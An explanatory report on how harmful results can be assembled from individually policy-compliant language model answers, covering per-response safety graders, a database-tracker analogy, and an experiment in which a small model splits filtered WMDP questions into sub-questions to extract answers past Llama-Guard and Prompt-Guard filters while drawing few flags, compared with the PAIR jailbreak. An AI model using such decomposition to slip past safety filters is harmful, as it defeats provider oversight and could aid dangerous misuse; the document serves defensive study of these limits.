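# Harm assembled from individually policy-compliant language model responses

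## What a per-response safety grader sees

Companies that deploy large language models use automated graders, which are classifiers or language models, to decide whether a model's output is safe. A per-response grader checks one response, usually with the prompt that produced it, against a written policy on what the model may and may not produce. It receives nothing about any other request. A person can split a task into pieces, ask for each piece separately and combine the results, which researchers call decomposition. Improving the grader's accuracy does not solve this problem, because each request and its response may comply with the policy even when the combined result is something the policy forbids.

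### Policy, prompt and response

Older graders do not receive the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and a classifier learns from the labels roughly where the boundary lies between compliant and violating text. If the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained. More recent graders take the policy as an input, along with the text they judge.

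Shieldstral, a small open-weights classifier from the French company Mistral, is a current example. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the deployer supplies a policy in plain language when using the model, for instance by asking whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. The model outputs yes or no. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the probabilities behind that output also give a continuous safety score, so a deployer can set a strict or lenient cut-off.

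OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does the same job more slowly, because it reasons through the policy before deciding. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the deployer puts the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The deployer also chooses the output: only a 0 or 1, the identifier of the rule the content breaks, or a label with a short rationale. The guide recommends that a policy contain definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples.

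A grader is supposed to judge the response, but the right verdict can depend on the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a response that opens "Sure, here is the recipe", which is harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked to make. A refusal is safe however bad the request, and an innocent request can draw a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues tested a guard on matched pairs, in which one prompt has both a safe and an unsafe completion. The guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. The developers designed a second round of training, on 106,043 responses, to address this and other errors, and it helped cut false alarms across six benchmarks by 38%.

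A per-response grader has only these three inputs. It has no information about what the same person asked an hour earlier, what another model supplied, or what happens to the answer once it leaves the system.

### Reward, filter and judge

Developers use such graders at three stages of a model's life. In training, the grader supplies a reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI built into GPT-5. One grader gives each response a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

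*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A fully compliant response with *h* = 0.3 receives a reward of 0.3. Both graders use only the prompt and the final response, so training pushes the model to help as much as the policy allows within one exchange.

In deployment, the grader acts as a filter. An input filter screens the request before the model answers, and an output filter screens the answer. HaloGuard 2.0 is an output filter that scores a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so the deployer can cut it off once harm appears. To save computing power in biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in the domain, and a reasoning model then compares that content with a detailed taxonomy. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent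 launches. Filters can also screen training data. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen its fine-tuning datasets.

The third use is judging safety tests, where the grader's verdicts become the tested model's published score. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and graded each answer separately. The judge in *CourtGuard* (2026) reads an attack prompt and the response, then returns a reason and a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

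Testers can make this examination much more thorough without changing what the judge looks at. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test with 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, gave at least one harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when the testers drew a small sample of answers, and to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 answers per query. The larger sample exposed rare failures, but each was a single response that was harmful by itself, and permitted answers would not have added to the count however many were drawn.

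Real graders also make many mistakes on the task they are meant to do. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave graders 1,000 conversations with purpose-written policies and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, named the exact set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a similar standard, counting a grader as correct only if it matches the reference labels under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%. These tests are hard, and a filter that only has to separate safe from unsafe does better. On adaptation to new policies, *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 score (which combines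 the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right) of 91.3% for Shieldstral and 94.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

Such errors will presumably shrink as models improve. The trouble with split tasks would remain if they fell to zero.

### One salary from two permitted totals

Suppose a firm lets its managers query a payroll database. To protect individuals, the database rejects any query for a total that covers fewer than five people. A manager asks for the combined salaries of the ten people in one office and receives 430,000. She then asks for the total for the nine people other than Tom and receives 388,000, which tells her that Tom earns 42,000.

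The database applied its rule correctly both times, since nine and ten are both more than five. The manager did the subtraction on her notepad, where the rule does not apply. Raising the minimum does little good. With a minimum of eight, the same two queries still pass, and with a minimum of ten, she needs only a slightly larger group, eleven people and then ten. The firm could refuse nine-person totals for this office, but a colleague drawing up a budget without the head of the office may need that total. The problem with the second query is its relation to the first, which a rule about the size of one group cannot take into account.

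A log of earlier queries would help against this manager. It would help less if two colleagues each asked one question and shared the answers, and not at all if the firm's annual report included the ten-person total, because the manager would then need only one query.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare this problem to an earlier one in data privacy. Early attempts to protect people in datasets removed names and other identifiers. Researchers then showed that some combinations of the remaining attributes were unique, so anyone with some background information could re-identify individuals. In response, researchers developed differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to data or to the answers to queries. In the payroll case, a little noise in each total would obscure Tom's salary, but it would also give everybody slightly wrong totals. Glukhov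 and colleagues argue that filtering direct answers leaves language models vulnerable in the same way that removing names left datasets vulnerable.

What the manager did is called inferential misuse here, which means working out a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues contrast the inferential adversary with a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output. For a security adversary, every query has a set of impermissible outputs, and the attack scores 1 if the model's response is in that set and 0 if it is not. An inferential adversary succeeds to the degree that the answers raise the adversary's confidence in the forbidden conclusion, which they formalize as a measure of leakage.

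Compositional misuse means using permitted outputs to build a harmful product or carry out a harmful action, often with more than one model. As a harmless analogy, suppose a school's writing assistant may not produce complete essays. Over a week, a student asks it for an outline and then for sample paragraphs, has another program join them up, and hands in a complete essay that the assistant was not allowed to write. Compositional misuse overlaps with inferential misuse, since a set of instructions is both knowledge and a product, but success is measured differently. A tester can check an inferred answer against the right answer, but has to try out an assembled product or assess it as a whole.

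### Attacks that end in a forbidden output

Some well-known attacks resemble decomposition but work differently. In prompt splitting, a user breaks up forbidden words inside a single prompt and has the model put them back together. This disguises only the input, so a successful attack still produces an answer to the forbidden question, as recognisable as it would have been without the disguise. In gradual escalation, a user starts a conversation with harmless requests and moves by degrees towards a harmful one, and a successful attack again produces a response that breaks the policy. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish both techniques from decomposition because they still depend on the model to produce a problematic output, so output filters could greatly limit them.

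The payroll database shows the same contrast. A user who spells Tom's name in fragments is still requesting one person's salary, and the database rejects any query that covers fewer than five people. A user who queries smaller and smaller non-overlapping teams is rejected at the first team of four. Of the three users, only the manager, who requests two large totals, gets answers to all her queries.

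An output guard could catch slow escalation, and Lenin and colleagues list this among the reasons for having one, but the error rates above suggest that real guards miss some of it. A conversation can also escalate but end with a response that still complies with the policy. If the user then assembles the forbidden result from earlier responses, that is decomposition, even though the conversation escalated.

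The experiments and incidents that follow differ in whether a grader that applied the policy to each response without error would have stopped them. This hypothetical grader receives the policy, the prompt and the response, and has no memory. It would stop prompt splitting, escalation and every harmful answer among the 10,000 samples per query, but it would not stop the subtraction.

Whether a perfect grader can stop decomposition depends on the policy and the prompt. The test takes the policy as written. A policy that banned every response with any conceivable part in a harm would let a perfect grader stop decomposition, but it would also block a great deal of ordinary work. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a user who clearly states a harmful aim should receive a refusal even where the information would otherwise be allowed. A perfect grader would therefore catch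 a piece whose prompt revealed the purpose, so decomposition gets past it only if no single piece reveals the purpose.

### Units and measures

A grader's unit of judgment is whatever it judges as a whole, which may be a response, an exchange, a conversation or a user's entire history. In the payroll case, the database checks one total, while an auditor who reads a week of queries together can notice two groups that differ by one person. The deployer often chooses the unit. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard can classify single messages, completions or full chats. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also distinguishes between what a monitor can see and how often it gives a score. A monitor may read everything so far and still score each new message. A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones.

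Three measures recur in the research on split tasks.

*Uplift* is how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a guarded model (a capable model that refuses harmful requests or sits behind safety filters) than without it. If a person answers 40 of 100 test questions alone and 55 with the model's help, the uplift is 15 points. Glukhov and colleagues measure risk similarly, by comparing an attacking model's confidence in the right answer before and after it questions the guarded one. The comparison matters because the attacker may have already known the answer, just as a manager who has seen Tom's payslip learns nothing from the two totals.

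The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. A monitor that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations has a rate of 2%. In Lenin and colleagues' analysis, for example, guards flagged the phrase "kill the lights". False positives become a burden at scale because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers misuse. Pramod and colleagues report the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches while its false-positive rate stays below 10%. At 10%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would raise 100,000 false alarms daily.

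*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pramod and colleagues' monitors that judged an AI agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's output. Monitors that judged the content of the messages scored only 0.52 on prompt injection. A high AUC does not guarantee a usable monitor, because AUC averages over every possible cut-off and a deployer has to choose one, usually among the strictest.

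## Inferring a forbidden answer from permitted ones

In the payroll case, the manager worked out Tom's salary on a notepad. Glukhov and colleagues automated that step. In their experiment, a small language model receives a question that a larger model's filters would block, sends the larger model other questions, and works out an answer from the replies. They measured how far those replies moved the small model towards the right answer. They posted the work in July 2024 and revised it that October, and an extended version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The results are dated because the models are from 2024, but later research on split questions builds on the same design.

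### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

The experiment needed questions that covered dangerous subjects and had known right answers. They came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The set is used to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning, which means removing such knowledge after training. Researchers still use it for unlearning, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

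The benchmark is public, so its questions could not themselves contain dangerous information. Li and colleagues had experts flag sensitive questions, removed those, and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question. The remaining questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. To test whether they are a good proxy for it, the researchers gave two open models 122 biology questions that had been removed as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning. The models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

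Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that experts did not regard the public questions as explicitly dangerous, but a safety filter may apply a stricter standard. For their 2024 experiment, they ran biology and chemistry questions through Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept the ones it labelled unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. They treated the correct answer to each as forbidden knowledge.

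### The attack and the filters

The questioned model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A small classifier called Prompt-Guard-86M screened incoming prompts for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), and Llama-Guard-3-8B screened both the prompts and the responses. If either filter flagged anything, the attacking model received no answer. Asking any of the selected questions directly would fail because Llama-Guard had already labelled them all unsafe.

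Glukhov and colleagues used two attacking models, each about a tenth of the size of the questioned one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had safety training and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 did not. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacking model reads the forbidden question and writes three sub-questions, each of which should make sense without the original.
2. It sends them separately to the questioned model, extracts the relevant part of each reply, and adds it to a running record.
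3. It reads the record and writes three more sub-questions, for a maximum of six exchanges.
4. It answers the original question with the record in view.

The researchers ran this five times per question. They left out questions on which the attacking model was already nearly certain of its answer.

For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method from 2023. PAIR also uses one model to question another, but each prompt is an attempt to get the forbidden answer itself. If an attempt fails, the attacking model revises the prompt and tries again. Both methods were limited to the same number of exchanges.

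### Forbidden outputs and forbidden beliefs

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces a forbidden output. This measure fits the security adversary, whose attack scores 1 for a forbidden output and 0 for any other. This definition assumes that attacker and defender both know which outputs are forbidden. A model is secure if the score is 0 for every input and every output. An error-free per-response grader could fully enforce this condition, because it applies to each exchange separately.

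The inferential adversary starts by assigning a prior probability to each possible answer to the forbidden question. Success depends on how much probability the replies shift to the answers that count as forbidden knowledge. In a multiple-choice test, only one answer does. The payroll manager succeeds completely by this measure, though she would score 0 as a security adversary.

### Impermissible information leakage

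Comparing the attacking model's accuracy before and after the attack would be the simplest way to measure a change in belief, but it would miss changes in confidence. A model that gives the right choice a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three 0.2 already answers correctly. If the replies raise that 0.4 to 0.9, the model becomes far more certain but its accuracy stays the same.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities would capture this change, but it treats every ninefold rise as equal, however small the probabilities are. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply it by the final belief and call the result impermissible information leakage:

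leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

Suppose the attacker's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is again 9, but the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02. Weighting by the final probability makes the second leakage smaller because an attacker that still gives the right answer less than a 1% chance has gained little and would presumably act on a different answer.

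In the payroll case, a manager who gave 42,000 a probability of 0.1 and then became certain of it would score ln 10, or about 2.30.

Averaging the measure over many questions can hide an attack's failures, because a rise in belief in the correct answer adds much more to the score than a fall subtracts. Starting from a pure guess of 0.25, a rise to 0.95 scores 1.27, while a fall to 0.05 scores only −0.08. An attack that had each of these results on half the questions would average 0.59, the same as an attack that raised the probability from 0.25 to about 0.63 on every question, even though the first would leave the attacker confidently wrong half the time.

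The same paper also proves how leakage can accumulate over many exchanges and what limiting it would cost ordinary users.

### Decomposition compared with a jailbreak

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR on average in every comparison. The table gives the mean leakage with its standard error. The flags are the average number of times a filter triggered during one attack of about six exchanges, so they can exceed 1.

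| Method | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

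Three of the four differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. With Llama as the attacking model, the p-values are 0.0055 for biology and 0.0004 for chemistry. With Mistral, the p-value is 0.0342 for biology but 0.317 for chemistry, where a difference of this size could easily be chance. Correcting for four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125 (0.05 divided by 4), which only the two Llama results meet. The evidence that decomposition beats PAIR is good with Llama but weaker with Mistral.

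The leakage from decomposition matters more than its lead over PAIR for understanding what per-response graders miss. All four decomposition averages are more than four standard errors above zero, so the replies moved the attacking models towards the forbidden answers with both filters running.

The flag counts also matter to a provider that blocks users after repeated flags. PAIR with Mistral drew about two flags per chemistry question, so a user running it would soon stand out. Decomposition with Llama drew 0.03 flags per biology question, or about one flag in 200 exchanges. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages would flag an ordinary user about as often.

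Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because its prompts have two conflicting goals: getting past the filters and obtaining a clear answer to a question that the filters forbid. An attacker using decomposition can learn something from every reply. In a biology example from the 2025 version of their paper, Mistral initially assigned a probability of 10% to the right choice and 84% to a wrong one. Decomposition raised the probability of the right choice to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25 in natural logarithms. PAIR raised it to 80%, a leakage of about 1.66. The filters flagged PAIR's first prompt but passed its second exchange, so a jailbreak can also leak forbidden knowledge through text that a filter accepts.

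### More questions and stronger defences

The 2025 version repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Glukhov and colleagues added cybersecurity and a second classifier, Google's ShieldGemma-9B, and kept every question that either classifier rated dangerous. This gave 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. They used three attacking models and four target models, and added ShieldGemma to the filters. Decomposition again leaked more information than PAIR on average and drew fewer flags. It was also faster, because it often needed fewer than six exchanges.

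This version also reports the share of the attacking model's initially wrong answers that each attack corrected. Decomposition did better on this measure too. The measure partly addresses the concern about averages because it counts actual changes of answer, but it leaves out answers that changed from right to wrong.

One of the models questioned was an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Its own accuracy on WMDP biology questions had fallen from 81.9% to 44.2%, yet decomposition worked about as well against it. This may be because unlearning removed some answers but left the facts from which an attacker could infer them. However, 44.2% is well above guessing, so the model had also kept some of the answers. The researchers lacked the resources to tune the unlearning and used settings from another model. More thorough unlearning might have resisted decomposition better.

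Decomposition also failed in many cases, usually because the attacking model wrote poor sub-questions. Some left out context that the questioned model needed. In cybersecurity, the attacking model asked about the values of variables in a program without including the program, and the questioned model replied that it could see no code. Other questions asked for a single fact that could not be inferred from anything else. Glukhov and colleagues found more of these single-fact questions in chemistry, which may help explain the lower leakage there.

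### From a right choice to a harm

Multiple choice makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in reality, where a person with an open question has no list of answers to choose from. The attacking model only has to distinguish the right answer from three others. A reply that rules out a wrong choice raises the probability of the right one, even if the attacking model could never have produced that answer by itself.

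Models can answer some WMDP questions from the choices alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions (31.8%) correctly without seeing the question. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 1.6%. Such results do not always mean that a question is defective. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model that sees "soda can" listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine may pick it as the only drink, or may infer that the question is about recycling. The leakage measure partly protects against these shortcuts, because a model that can use one will already favour the right choice before the attack, but it does not remove the advantage of comparing four choices.

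A second doubt is whether all the pieces were permitted. The evidence that they were is that two or three automated filters let them through, and filters make mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues found that some sub-questions repeated the forbidden question. If a filter missed one of these and the questioned model answered it, the leakage came from an ordinary filter failure that a perfect grader would have prevented. The published averages include any such cases, so they probably overstate how much a perfect grader would let through, but they do not show by how much.

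The comparison also takes as its baseline what the attacking model knows alone, without a search engine or a textbook. Some of the leaked knowledge may be easy to find elsewhere, so the scores may overstate how much the questioned model added to the real danger. The choice of Llama has a similar effect, because anyone can download its weights and run it without filters. The experiment therefore makes most sense as a stand-in for attacks on closed models, whose filters are harder to avoid.

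Even a large and genuine rise in belief leaves most of the steps needed to cause harm undone. Li and colleagues divide the chemical threat into five stages, from obtaining materials to deployment, and several of these require skilled work and evading the authorities. One correct multiple-choice answer covers a small part of one stage. The 2025 results also suggest that decomposition may have helped least on the questions where the attacker most needed help, since the attacks gained less when the attacking model was more uncertain at the start.

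Glukhov and colleagues expected this to change as open models became better at reasoning and asking useful questions. Their attacking models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and were not specially trained to split up questions. Later researchers have tested newer models on harder questions, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could extract today.

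## Why small leaks add up, and what limiting them costs

The 2024 experiments tested only a few models with particular filters, so a better filter might have stopped the attacks. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had argued that no filter on single outputs could exclude every harmful combination. Their later paper replaces this all-or-nothing standard with a limit on how much a series of answers can leak, and works out how much less useful the answers would be to people with honest questions.

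### What a filter cannot tell from meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, use the term semantic censorship for filtering that judges text by its meaning. Syntactic censorship looks for fixed patterns, such as words on a list. A grader that applies a written policy to each response separately is a semantic filter.

Code is especially hard to judge by meaning. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. A filter that must recognise all harmful code will therefore get some code wrong. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is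 also hard on real computers.

Their main theorem covers outputs of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own answer.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one the user has in mind.
- If a text is forbidden, an encoded copy is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it.

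Under these assumptions, a consistent policy must permit every output or none. Suppose a policy permits weather reports and forbids medical records. Some cipher turns a particular medical record into a particular weather report. A filter that reads only the weather report cannot rule out that the report is an encoded medical record, so by the third assumption it must forbid the report, which contradicts the policy.

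In the proof, any possible hidden meaning is enough to forbid a text. A provider that accepts a small risk of error can let weather reports through, because hardly any of them are coded medical records. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but still allows a low error rate. It applies only to filters that read the output alone. An error-free grader that also reads the prompt could find the instruction to encode there. Glukhov and colleagues do not extend the theorem to input filters, though they expect prompts that contain programs to raise the difficulty described by Rice's theorem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues have studied computational obstacles to filtering harmful prompts.

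The argument about combinations does apply to the error-free grader. The 2023 paper describes a forbidden text *w* as a structure *S* that joins permitted expressions:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

If the user requests each expression in a separate conversation, the filter never has the other expressions or the structure. Blocking every component of a harmful text would, at the extreme, mean blocking letters, which would make the model useless. One way to exclude harmful combinations, described by Glukhov and colleagues, is to restrict the model to an approved list of inputs and outputs and check every combination in advance. They note that this could take unreasonable resources and that the model would become little more than a lookup table.

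The letters example also shows a weakness in the argument. A user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only if the user knows the structure and which pieces to request. The argument shows that forbidden combinations remain possible, but does not measure how much the model contributes to them. The leakage measure in the 2024 paper measures that contribution, and the letters score zero because they do not change what the user believes.

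### A limit on each answer and on the total

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Glukhov and colleagues use expected leakage, the average over the answers it might give. If half of those answers leak 0.8 and the others leak nothing, the expected leakage is 0.4.

They then define an information censorship mechanism as any procedure between the model and the user that keeps expected leakage at or below a limit, ε. The limit must hold for the most revealing question an attacker could ask and for every set of starting beliefs the provider considers possible.

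A provider would like to set such a limit on whole series of questions, but there are too many to check. A list of only 1,000 questions contains about 8 trillion different sets of five. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit each answer separately and derive a limit for *k* answers together:

total expected leakage ≤ *k*ε + dependence between the answers

For each answer after the first, the dependence term measures how much the earlier answers would help someone who already knows the forbidden fact to predict that answer.

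Suppose the forbidden fact is the temperature of a sealed room, and each answer is a reading from a different thermometer with its own random error. If you already know the temperature, one thermometer's reading doesn't help you predict another's. The dependence term is therefore zero, so if each of ten readings leaks at most 0.05, together they leak at most 0.5.

For the payroll totals, however, the dependence term is large, because someone who knows Tom's salary can calculate the nine-person total exactly from the ten-person total. Either total alone reveals little about his salary, but the two together can leak far more than the sum of their separate leaks. A provider could therefore allow only answers that each leak almost nothing, apply that rule correctly every time, and still have no useful limit on total leakage.

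Glukhov and colleagues say that the term is zero if the model's outputs are deterministic or independent once the forbidden answer is fixed. They suggest this could happen where every output follows from a single true value. The payroll totals are exact, but they do not meet this condition because they also depend on nine other salaries.

The published proof has a gap. Leakage counts only gains in belief in forbidden conclusions, but the last step of the proof sums over all conclusions. Suppose a hidden fact has a 10% chance of being "yes", and only "yes" is forbidden knowledge. The first answer is the result of a coin toss. The second repeats that result if the fact is "no" and reverses it if the fact is "yes". Each answer alone looks like a fair toss and leaks nothing, but together they reveal the fact. The expected leakage is 0.1 × ln 10 (about 0.23), which exceeds the formula's maximum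 of 0.1 × ln 2 (about 0.07).

The formula does hold if leakage includes every conclusion, permitted or forbidden. So a provider could still rely on it by limiting everything an answer reveals about the question, but this would make answers even less useful to honest users.

The theorem covers only non-adaptive mechanisms, which treat every question as if it were the user's first. Glukhov and colleagues chose this case because an attacker can start a new conversation for each question, which leaves the mechanism with no record of its earlier answers. An adaptive mechanism could refuse the second payroll total after releasing the first, but it would need that record.

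The theorem also assumes that the list of questions is fixed in advance, but the attacking models in the 2024 experiments wrote later questions after reading earlier replies. The theorem does not cover such attacks, so they might leak more than the limit.

### One answer in 200

To show what a mechanism of this kind might look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. With probability *t*, the mechanism returns the model's answer. Otherwise it returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The probability is

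*t* = ε / (the most that one unfiltered answer can leak)

with a maximum of 1.

Suppose one answer can leak at most 1.0, and the provider wants 100 questions to leak no more than 0.5 in total. If the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 on average. The mechanism therefore sets *t* at 0.005 and answers one question in 200.

A user who asks all 100 questions receives half an answer on average, and has a 61% chance of receiving none. Lowering the limit on questions does not raise this average. With a limit of ten, the mechanism answers one question in 20, so the average is still half an answer. The expected number of answers is always the total allowance divided by the most that one answer can leak.

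The guarantee also holds only on average. An attacker who receives an answer gets all of it, which may leak the full 1.0. In the example, 39% of attackers who use all their questions would get at least one answer.

The provider must also enforce the limit of 100 questions, and a grader that sees only one exchange cannot do this. An attacker with ten accounts could ask 1,000 questions, which raises the maximum total leakage from 0.5 to 5. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Position*, the conference version of the 2023 paper, that an attacker can spread pieces across conversations, accounts and publicly available models.

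If an empty reply is worth nothing to honest users, the model keeps only a fraction *t* of its usefulness to them wherever the provider applies the mechanism. In the example, *t* is 0.5%. The fraction is the same for a question about baking bread as for a dangerous one, because *t* is set by the most revealing question anyone could ask. A provider could exempt harmless topics, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them, and decomposition relies on pieces that look harmless.

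### What honest users can still learn

Randomised response is a crude mechanism, and a better one might withhold less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore derive a ceiling that applies to every mechanism with a limit of ε per answer. They assume that an honest user also wants to learn something, and they measure the benefit as the information gained about the user's own question. For any one answer:

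benefit ≤ ε + *U* + *P*

*U* is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if the forbidden answer were known. *P* is what an attacker learns from the answer about permitted conclusions. The forbidden question and attacker beliefs with the lowest *U* + *P* set the ceiling.

Suppose Tom's exact salary is forbidden, and a clerk needs to know whether Tom earns more than 40,000 because that decides which pension scheme Tom joins. Anyone who knew the salary could answer that, so *U* is zero. If the clerk instead asks how many sick days the office took last year, Tom's salary is no help, so *U* equals the clerk's whole uncertainty and the ceiling does not restrict the clerk at all.

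*P* can leave more room, because an answer that convinces an attacker of something permitted does not count as leakage, so a mechanism could let it through. If *U* and *P* are both zero, only ε remains. With ε at 0.005, an honest user could then gain less than 1% of the ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The ceiling is therefore lowest where honest and malicious users need the same facts. For example, a pharmacist who asks which doses of a medicine are dangerous wants much the same knowledge as a poisoner. The theorem does not show how common such overlaps are. A particular mechanism may also serve honest users worse than the ceiling allows.

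### Trackers and privacy budgets

Database researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s. Like the payroll system, their databases blocked queries about small groups. They also blocked queries about very large groups, because someone could subtract a large group's total from the total for everyone to get the figure for the few people left out.

In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that such limits almost always fail. Their method relies on a tracker, a permitted group that the questioner uses to calculate a forbidden total. In their example, a college database holds records on 12 people and answers only queries about groups of two to ten. The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science, and uses the men as the tracker:

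1. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, so everyone together earns $194,000.
2. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000. The women plus Dodd earn $90,000, since she is already one of them.
3. These last two totals add up to $209,000. They count everyone once and Dodd a second time, so she earns $209,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

The same tracker works for any protected group in the database, and the questioner needs no prior knowledge of anyone's record. If the database refuses queries about groups smaller than *m* or larger than *n* − *m*, where *n* is the number of records, then any group of between 2*m* and *n* − 2*m* people can serve as a tracker. With 1,000 records and a minimum of 100, any group of 200 to 800 people would work. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure its records.

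*Secure Databases* (1979) attributes the problem to the protection mechanisms of the time, which kept no history of the information already given out. The same description fits graders that judge each response separately.

One response, proposed by Denning, was to make answers less exact by calculating each statistic from a random sample of the group, so that the questioner could not control exactly which records it covered. As the group grows, exposing an individual takes more effort and the relative error shrinks, so analysts who study large groups lose little accuracy. Randomised response for language models lacks this advantage because it withholds the same share of answers from everyone.

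Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a database's answers. Researchers developed it after removing names had failed to protect privacy. Each noisy answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the database stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simplest version the amounts add up, so ten answers at 0.1 each use 1.0.

The term *k*ε in the leakage theorem adds up the same way, but the privacy guarantee is stronger. It protects Tom even from a questioner who knows the other nine salaries, so it has no separate term for dependence. It also holds when the questioner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

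### Where the comparison fails

Dangerous knowledge has no clear unit to protect, unlike a database of personal records, where differential privacy compares the answers the database would give with and without one person's record. Glukhov and colleagues define forbidden knowledge as a set of malicious questions and the answers to them that count as harmful, but their theorems take both sets as given. A provider would have to write those lists, and experts disagree about what belongs on them. The guarantee would not cover any malicious question the provider left out. It also depends on which starting beliefs the provider thinks an attacker could have, whereas differential privacy needs no assumption about what an attacker already knows.

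Privacy research also benefits because analysts often don't need the individual records that a database protects. An economist usually wants the average salary, and noise that hides one person's salary hardly changes an average over 10,000 people, so the result is still useful. But someone who asks a language model how a chemical reaction works wants the explanation itself, and small errors in it may make it useless or dangerous.

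A database owner can sometimes stop releasing information once the budget runs out, but a model provider has much less control because users can get the remaining pieces from textbooks and other companies' models.

These differences weaken the case for copying differential privacy directly, but the basic lesson from databases still applies because trackers combine answers regardless of the subject.

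### Worst cases and ordinary use

These results all concern the worst case, whether that is the most revealing question, the best-placed attacker or the most awkward program. A provider might object that they have little bearing on ordinary use, where most people are honest and many attackers are clumsy. Banks and hospitals also rely on safeguards that a perfect opponent could defeat.

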